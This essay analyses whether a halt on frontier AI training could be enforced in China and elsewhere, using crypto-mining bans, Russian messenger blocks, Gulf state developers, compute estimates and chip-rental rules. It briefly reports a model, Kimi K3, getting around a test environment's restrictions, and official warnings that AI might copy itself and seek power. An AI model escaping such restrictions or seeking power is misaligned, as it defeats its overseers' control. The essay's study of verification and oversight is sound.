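Figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance imply that mining in Kazakhstan grew from about 22 EH/s in August 2021 to 25 EH/s in January 2022. The country's share of world hashrate fell from 18.1% to 13.2% over those months, which is the usual evidence that the restrictions worked, but it fell because mining grew faster in the rest of the world. The figures also end before the February raids. Later estimates are better evidence of a decline. Philpot puts Kazakhstan at about 15 EH/s in June 2026, or 1.6% of a world total that had grown fivefold since January 2022.

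Electricity rationing probably did more than the raids to cause this. The state utility gives miners its lowest priority, and by late 2022 the country's largest mine was running only at night and on weekends, on power imported from Russia. Some unregistered miners are rumoured to have moved and hidden again.

Official production figures give a rough idea of how much mining is still unlicensed. Licensed miners produced 519.5 bitcoins in the first five months of 2026, according to *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* (Valiyeva, 2026). The bitcoin network pays out about 450 new coins a day, or roughly 68,000 over that period. Hashrate Index estimated that Kazakhstan had 1.8% of world hashrate in March, and at that share its miners should have earned about 1,200 coins over the five months. Either that estimate is much too high or more than half of the country's mining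 is unlicensed. Tengrinews' *Mining farm was uncovered in Astana* describes one unlicensed site in the capital where investigators seized nearly 1,300 machines and a transformer substation.

Kazakhstan's government now wants crypto miners back and is offering them cheap energy. *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field gas* (Euronews, 2026) describes one offer. Under another, large miners can buy electricity at capped prices if they give the state 10% of their coins after power costs. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that this second scheme has 300 megawatts to allocate and that each applicant needs a data centre of at least 150 megawatts at a single address. Two such sites at full power would use the whole allocation. Officials could easily supervise so few sites, but the state would lose income by closing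 them.

### Iran's licences and Russia's regional bans

Iran legalised cryptocurrency mining in 2019, partly to earn money that American sanctions could not easily block. Licensed miners paid far more for electricity than households did, which gave miners a reason to skip the licence and use subsidised power. In May 2021, after widespread blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for the summer and said that about 85% of it was unlicensed. Fortune (2021) reports that the government later let miners resume under a tight electricity quota, and that miners have opened fire on the authorities. The state power company searches for and seizes hidden machines, and has offered rewards to informers.

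Many miners ignored the summer halt. The Cambridge centre's data show 3.75 EH/s coming from Iran in August 2021, when all mining there was banned. By January 2022 the figure had dropped by 94%, to 0.23 EH/s, but Iranian miners may have been hiding their location, as Chinese miners did, rather than complying. According to Philpot, Iran was back at roughly 9 EH/s before American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy infrastructure in February 2026, and then fell to about 2, apparently a larger reduction than the inspectors had achieved.

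Philpot describes the Iranian industry as state-linked. Iran's power company wants to prevent blackouts, but other parts of the state have wanted the bitcoin.

Russia legalised cryptocurrency mining in November 2024 and then banned it in places where electricity was short. BFM.ru's *В Московском регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* (2026) lists earlier bans in southern Siberia and in several republics of the North Caucasus, including Chechnya and Dagestan. In August 2026 the government extended the ban to Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of Kursk (Abay, 2026, *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in Moscow, Kursk*). That ban runs until the end of 2032. Grid companies look for unusual electricity use and disconnect illegal mines, while the police seize equipment.

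There seems to be no public measure of how many miners in the banned regions have stopped. Nationally, a deputy finance minister said in June 2025 that only about 30% of miners had joined the official register. Russia's share of world hashrate was still 17.2% a year later, the second highest after the United States, but this doesn't show that the regional bans failed, because miners can comply by moving to another part of Russia. A regional ban protects the local power grid even if miners move, but it would be useless against AI, because a model trained in Siberia works just as well in Moscow.

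Russian cryptocurrency miners are also becoming harder for grid companies to detect. Grid power costs them more than 5 roubles per kilowatt-hour, but sites with their own gas generators can get it for 2.5 to 3.5, according to Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* (2026). A mine that generates its own electricity does not appear in a grid company's records. An AI developer with its own power plant would also be absent from those records, although the plant would be hard to hide.

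### How Russia learned to block a messenger

The Russian government has become better at blocking the messaging service Telegram over repeated attempts. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered a block because Telegram had refused to give the security service the keys to users' encrypted messages. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, then sent internet providers lists of addresses to block. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so Roskomnadzor blocked millions of those companies' addresses.

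Russia's block on Telegram disrupted online shops, banks and other services that had nothing to do with the app. Telegram kept working for most people, its Russian audience grew, and government bodies used it too. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020, saying that Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, was willing to help fight terrorism and extremism.

By then Russia was building a better system. A law that took effect in November 2019 required internet providers to install state-supplied equipment that inspects traffic and can recognise a particular service even when its address changes. Roskomnadzor controls the equipment centrally, so it no longer has to rely on each provider to carry out its orders. It first used the system on a large scale in March 2021, to slow down Twitter.

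In August 2025 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, saying criminals used them for fraud and sabotage. From September, sellers had to install a Russian messenger called Max on new phones. In February 2026 the authorities blocked WhatsApp and began slowing Telegram across the country, despite complaints from soldiers and pro-war bloggers who relied on Telegram. People can still get around such restrictions with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their traffic, but this takes effort, and Russia restricts VPNs as well.

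Since 2018, the regulator had become able to act directly on the traffic, and the government had gained a domestic replacement that it wanted people to use. The block on WhatsApp also came more than six years after the equipment law. Governments could similarly fit data centres with centrally operated controls, so that local officials and companies could not quietly ignore an order, but they would have to design and install these controls first. Russia's equipment works because messages have to cross a provider's network, whereas a training run can stay inside one building. Traffic inspection would be more useful against developers who rent chips abroad, if inspectors could tell their connections from ordinary business traffic.

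### When the ruler owns the developer

Gulf governments would have to enforce a ban largely against themselves. The Strategist notes that the United Arab Emirates' sovereign wealth fund backs G42, the country's best-known AI company, and that G42's chairman is the government's national security adviser. The adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother. A state-funded research centre in the country, the Technology Innovation Institute, developed the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia's main developer, Humain, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it.

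The principal–agent problem is much smaller in the Gulf states. A crown prince who chairs a company can ask what its chips are being used for and dismiss a manager who lies. Rulers have only a few such organisations to watch, and no provincial governor could protect one from the ruling family. If the rulers sincerely wanted to stop AI training, they could probably do so faster than China.

However, punishment would no longer deter violations. A fine on Humain would move money from one part of the Saudi state to another, and the person deciding whether to impose it would also be the one who gained from the forbidden model. No independent court, legislature or rival company could compel enforcement. The ban would hold only as long as the rulers restrained themselves, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they had.

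Venezuela shows how a state can exempt itself from its own restriction. It reaffirmed a total ban on bitcoin mining in May 2026, but its estimated hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot quotes an analyst who says that the state does most of the mining and that the crackdown targets private miners who use the residential grid. Gulf rulers might likewise forbid private companies to train large models but continue the work in a state laboratory.

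The main outside check on the Gulf developers is their dependence on American chips. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements largely meant to keep the technology from reaching China.

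American pressure has already changed G42's behaviour. As it sought closer ties with American companies, it began removing Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms, because it needed American technology more than it needed that business. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

A limit on training could work in the same way. The United States could require G42 and Humain to report large training runs and admit inspectors, and refuse further chips if they broke the agreement. This threat would be strongest while the companies were still expanding. Withholding new chips does not switch off those already installed. At about 40% of their maximum speed, 35,000 GB300s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in less than two days.

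The existing conditions are not known to limit the size or ability of the models that either company trains. The United States also has an interest in the Gulf industry. American chipmakers want the sales, and OpenAI is a partner in a huge data-centre campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. If American companies depended on Gulf money and electricity, their government might be as reluctant to enforce a limit as a Chinese city is to close its largest employer.

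### Which conditions made the difference

The table checks these cases against the four conditions under which a restriction should hold. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Few targets | Visible activity | Officials without a stake | Sustained attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, registered mines | Fairly few | Yes | Mostly | About four years | Most lost grid power |
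| Kazakhstan, unregistered mines | No | To power suppliers | Not before 2022 | Uneven | Many closed, some probably remain |
| Iran, mining | No | Partly | No | Mostly during shortages | Much continued |
| Russia, regional mining bans | No | Partly | Unclear | Bans last for years | Unknown |
| Russia, Telegram in 2018–2020 | One service, many providers | Yes | Mixed | Faded | Failed |
| Russia, messengers in 2025–2026 | Few services | Yes | Mostly | Strong so far | Works on users without a VPN |

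Officials' stake in cryptocurrency mining seems to best explain how enforcement went in Kazakhstan and Iran. Kazakhstan's hidden mines used enough electricity for suppliers to notice, but large ones closed only after their owners lost political protection. Iran used informers and seizures, but the state also wanted bitcoin. In Russia, visibility alone was clearly not enough to enforce the 2018 ban on Telegram, since anyone with a phone could see that the app still worked. Sustained attention is the better explanation there, because it gave the government time to build equipment that took blocking decisions away from internet providers.

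These cases are too few to separate the effects of the different conditions reliably. Kazakhstan had a power crisis, deadly protests and a purge of the old elite within a few months, and any of these might have been enough to close the cryptocurrency mines. Most of the recent hashrate figures come from a single company, and most of the enforcement figures come from governments. The two Gulf states would be the clearest test of whether having few targets is enough to make a ban enforceable, but neither has publicly tried to stop its own developers from training a model.

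## Whether a halt on AI training could be enforced: official statements and expert arguments

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. Nine days earlier, Xi had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China (2026), in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, interprets this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is going wrong.

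Chinese regulators warned about losing control of AI before Xi did. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo, an AI safety framework issued in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later, the CAC added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then described loss of control as a threat to human survival.

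### What the statements can show

None of this is support for a halt. In the same speech, Xi called AI a new engine of world economic growth, urged countries to share open-source models, and compared AI to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". His remedies were new laws and the monitoring and emergency systems he had already called for in April 2025. A company could comply with all of these and still train larger models.

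It is also unclear what Xi means by control. Arcesati points out that Chinese policy documents have used the word to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that the leadership shares many AI safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers never intended. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech treated preserving people's own judgement and power as part of human control.

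The speech still matters because Chinese officials look to the leadership for cues about what to enforce. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects it to lead to stricter rules on releasing models, with more testing of their capabilities beforehand and tighter limits on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI, if at all. She thinks Chinese companies' progress has given Beijing a reason to engage with the risks other countries worry about, since it wants to lead on AI governance. She leaves open whether the change in emphasis will affect policy.

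Xi was speaking partly to foreign governments. At the conference he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Hajdari reports that its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but no major Western democracy. Warning about AI risk helps to recruit members without requiring China to give anything up.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements going back to 2017. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt, and it chose statements it found encouraging. Most of them call for cooperation or a larger role for the United Nations. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, came closest to endorsing a halt in 2023, when he said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The strongest warnings come from scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 open letter asking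 for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned of existential risks. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, so they have some access to policymakers, but neither has authority over companies.

Chinese government spending and planning, however, favor AI development. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) describes a January meeting at which Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and asked for a whole-of-nation effort to remove obstacles to it.

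Rivalry with the United States makes a unilateral halt even less likely. Xi told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier that day Trump had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

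Xi has probably never had to decide whether to accept a joint halt, because no American president is known to have offered one. His statements make it somewhat easier to imagine him agreeing, but a measure that required China to sacrifice something, such as delaying a leading company's next model on safety grounds, would be better evidence.

### Could the agencies that test chatbots stop training?

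Optimists can argue that if China's leadership did want a halt, the CAC could help enforce it. The CAC already makes companies adjust their chatbots until its testers are satisfied. It could add tests for dangerous abilities, in which it has started to take an interest. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. No court or opposition party would obstruct a halt. Trump made a cruder version of this argument in an interview quoted in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), saying that China had no guardrails except that "whatever President Xi says goes".

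Sceptics reply that the CAC sees a model only after training and never sees one that a company does not release. Hajdari reports that China's reviews also do not cover changes a company makes to a model after release.

A second objection is that China has no AI regulator independent of its leaders. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese authorities have not proposed this, though their standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. I think the objection is weaker if the leaders sincerely want the ban, because inspectors would then need independence from companies and provincial governments. A central agency that answers only to Xi might be more independent of them than an ordinary regulator in a democracy.

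The lack of independence does more harm earlier, when leaders are deciding whether AI is dangerous enough to restrict. Chan told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Foreign groups have found some of the problems. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Moonshot's Kimi K3 get around the restrictions of a test environment, and a team with roots in California reported a "fleet" of Tencent-linked agents seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. Chinese evaluators also publish some findings, so the leadership does not depend entirely on what companies choose to report.

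Local governments are a more serious obstacle. Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, is due to get almost 90 data centres, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which retells a CNN report. A restaurant owner there said construction had doubled his daily customers, and CNN found none of the public opposition that data centres face in the United States, so city officials would not want to tell the tenants to leave.

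A halt on training would let data centres go on answering users' questions, so Ulanqab could keep its buildings and much of its income. In this respect a halt would be less harsh than the mining ban, which left the machines with no legal use in China. Beijing also has its own reasons to restrain the provinces. In January, Xi warned them against reckless spending on AI, after earlier building sprees had left national data centres with idle computing power.

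Both replies create difficulties for inspectors. If a data centre may run models but not train them, someone has to keep checking which it is doing. Idle capacity is also attractive to a developer that wants to train in secret, because an owner with unused servers has little reason to question a paying customer.

The last objection is that the leadership would lift the ban once it did damage, just as it eased the crackdown on platform companies. The damage would depend largely on whether American companies stopped too. If they did, Chinese companies would still lose sales and investors but would not fall further behind. Optimists can therefore answer this objection well only if the halt is joint, and each government would accept a joint halt only if it could check that the other was complying.

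### A frontier training run in Inner Mongolia

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, an American model, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Suppose a Chinese developer wanted to match it in 100 days, roughly the time that Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives for the original GPT-4. With each H100 again running at 40% of its maximum speed (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) for 8.64 million seconds, the developer would need

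5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 H100s

At 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, they would draw about 190 megawatts. That is consistent with Poleg's estimate in *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, that the largest run draws more than 100 megawatts.

No single site in China is publicly known to have that many chips. One of the largest is Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus's three working AI buildings have the computing power of 81,000 H100s and use 170 megawatts. The whole campus would need about six months to do as much computation as Grok 4's training took, and probably longer if Huawei's chips ran at less than 40% of their maximum.

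Six months is slow but not unreasonable for a training run. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and a site would need roughly 53,000 H100s or their equivalent to finish within that time. The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, built by the energy company Envision, might just have enough. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that its first 120 megawatts are complete. If that part provides as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, it has the equivalent of 57,000 H100s.

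There seems to be no full public count of such sites. But Cottier and Bye rank Horinger among China's largest AI data centres in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), so probably only a handful of places could host a run of this size today. There will soon be more, as Envision plans to reach 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, could have the equivalent of 151,000 H100s in December 2027. DeepSeek is also reportedly planning a large site in Ulanqab (Global Times, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026).

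An inspector using only satellite images could have followed the Horinger campus from the start. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Later images showed cooling towers and backup generators, then coloured smears where the fans were turning, water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much electricity they used. Xataka describes two checks on that estimate, a substation that can supply 304 megawatts and backup generators that can supply 230 megawatts.

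The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the whole Horinger area, and it infers the type of chip partly from Huawei's sales. A Chinese official could go inside and count the chips. The local government already keeps useful records. In September, for example, it announced that another of the buildings had completed its acceptance filing, before anyone thought it was in use.

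The pictures and a count of the chips would not reveal what the site was computing or for whom. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many such systems are available remotely, so their location does not show who uses them. Cottier and Bye found Huawei documents describing the Horinger servers as suitable for both training and running large models. An inspector would need the operator's records of each job or probes on the chips' power cables. A power meter at the gate might be less informative at Galaxy, where Envision is installing wind farms and large batteries that could smooth out changes in the servers' demand.

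Inspectors would also have to monitor continuously. At 40% of its maximum speed, Horinger could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than nine hours. Monthly visits would almost certainly miss a run that short.

### Smaller runs and published models

Training runs as large as Grok 4's are the easiest to find, and Chinese companies have made good models with far less computing power. By the same arithmetic, 4,300 H100s could repeat Qwen3-Max's training in 100 days. They would draw about 6 megawatts, or about 9 if the developer used chips like Horinger's. Both are below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. The developer could also hide the run inside a large legal site. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month.

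Enforcement gets harder as developers learn to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a model as good as Grok 4 halved every year, then after four years a company would need about 9,000 H100s instead of 145,000, and the power demand would fall from 190 megawatts to 12. The real rate could be faster or slower, and a ban that stopped most experiments would presumably slow it. But a ban with a fixed limit on FLOP would allow more capable models each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites.

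A secret site using Chinese chips would be easier for inspectors to spot than one using Nvidia's, because it would need a bigger power connection and more cooling to do the same amount of computing. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as China's with the same electricity.

Published models are harder to deal with, because no government can recall the copies that developers have downloaded and could train further. The Chinese government could forbid further releases, but Xi's speech encouraged them. One reason, in Schaefer's view, is that free Chinese models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. She also notes that training costs and safety risks are pushing companies to keep their best models closed, which would incidentally make a later halt more effective.

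### Chips rented abroad

For several years Chinese companies could get around the chip shortage at home by renting chips abroad. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips, as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. American rules from 2023 forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting.

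On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies computing power of more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure American export law uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s.

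Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule addresses some obvious workarounds. The rule adds together linked data centres that share work, and it counts a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries as Chinese. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips installed abroad before it took effect if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

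The Commerce Department bureau that wrote the announcement says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive American technology (BIS, 2026). It is not meant to halt training, and American developers can still train whatever they like. But it would help a Chinese government that wanted to enforce a ban beyond its own borders. BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how these data centres check who owns their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Companies that lose their rented chips may move more of their training back to China, where officials can reach it.

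Small training runs would still escape enforcement. A Chinese company that stayed within the limit by renting 750 H100s could pass the draft treaty's threshold in about 39 days and repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about five months. It could do the same at several unlinked data centres. But a run the size of Grok 4's would take those 750 chips more than 50 years.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill to give the agency authority over remote access. A data centre could cite both facts in court to challenge the rule. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered these rentals from the start.

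The rule could also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate. It took effect on the day Xi and Trump met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to it. In his July speech, Xi had criticised countries that define national security too broadly in AI and put their own security above that of others. Leaders who believe the United States wants to hold China back will suspect the same motive behind a proposed halt.

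### The state's own laboratories

Everything so far concerns companies. A government could shut down every private developer and keep training AI in a military or state laboratory, where the usual ways of catching a violation would do little. A state laboratory doesn't need customers or investors. Its staff may face prison for talking about their work, and the officials who would punish a company are colleagues of the people doing the training.

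At present, a secret state project would probably have to get much of its hardware from the private sector. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that industry's systems had grown faster than those of governments and universities. A ban on private training could solve that problem for the state by making thousands of chips and many of China's best AI engineers available.

In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. If his ministry believes this, it already has good reason to want its own model for defence, which could also be used for attack.

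The Soviet Union set a troubling precedent when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. The convention had no inspections, and the Russian government admitted the violation only in 1992.

The United States would want proof that both private and state training had stopped in China, because if it halted its own laboratories and China halted only its companies, the Chinese state could end up with the most advanced AI in the world. China would have the same worry about the Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies. Proof that Alibaba and DeepSeek had stopped training would not be enough, and each side would also want to know where the chips from the other's companies had gone.

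Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement covers how armed forces use AI models but does not restrict them from training models.

### Checking a halt from outside

The table compares the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying a halt, including the draft treaty's monitored facilities. It also includes two measures meant for other purposes, the American rule on rented chips and Anthropic's idea of independent monitors inside companies. Those monitors could also confirm that a company was not training AI.

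| Measure | What it could reveal or prevent | Whether China would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and whether they are running | No |
| Tracing chip sales | Roughly how many chips China has | No for imported chips, partly for Chinese ones |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | Large Chinese runs on American chips | No, but the host countries would |
| Power probes on chips | Whether chips are training or doing other work | Yes |
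| Monitors inside companies and data centres | What each site is computing | Yes |
| A register of all chips, kept in monitored sites | Missing chips, including the state's | Yes |

The measures that need no cooperation are improving. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that its satellite and permit data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites. That is well above the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could place in a particular building, perhaps because Epoch AI had recently expanded its coverage. But tracing sales may become less useful. Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei's own Ascend 910Cs (about 105,000, by Epoch AI's estimate), so an American official cannot count them from Nvidia's sales records.

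By a rough calculation, China could still hide a training run well above the draft treaty's limit. Suppose satellites find every site above 10 megawatts and China builds one just below that size with chips like those at Horinger. The site would have the equivalent of about 4,800 H100s and could complete a run of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months. That is 45 times the treaty's limit and three times the compute used to train Qwen3-Max, but less than a tenth of that used for Grok 4. Several such sites working together could do more. Foreign governments might therefore notice preparations for a run the size of Grok 4's without China's help, but they could not confirm that China was keeping to a limit anywhere near as low as the treaty's.

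To do that, they would need people or instruments inside Chinese data centres, including military ones. China would have strong reasons to refuse, because inspectors looking for forbidden training could also learn how much computing power its armed forces had and what they used it for. It would certainly ask for the same access to American sites. The current talks are far from such an arrangement. Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which doesn't require inspectors.
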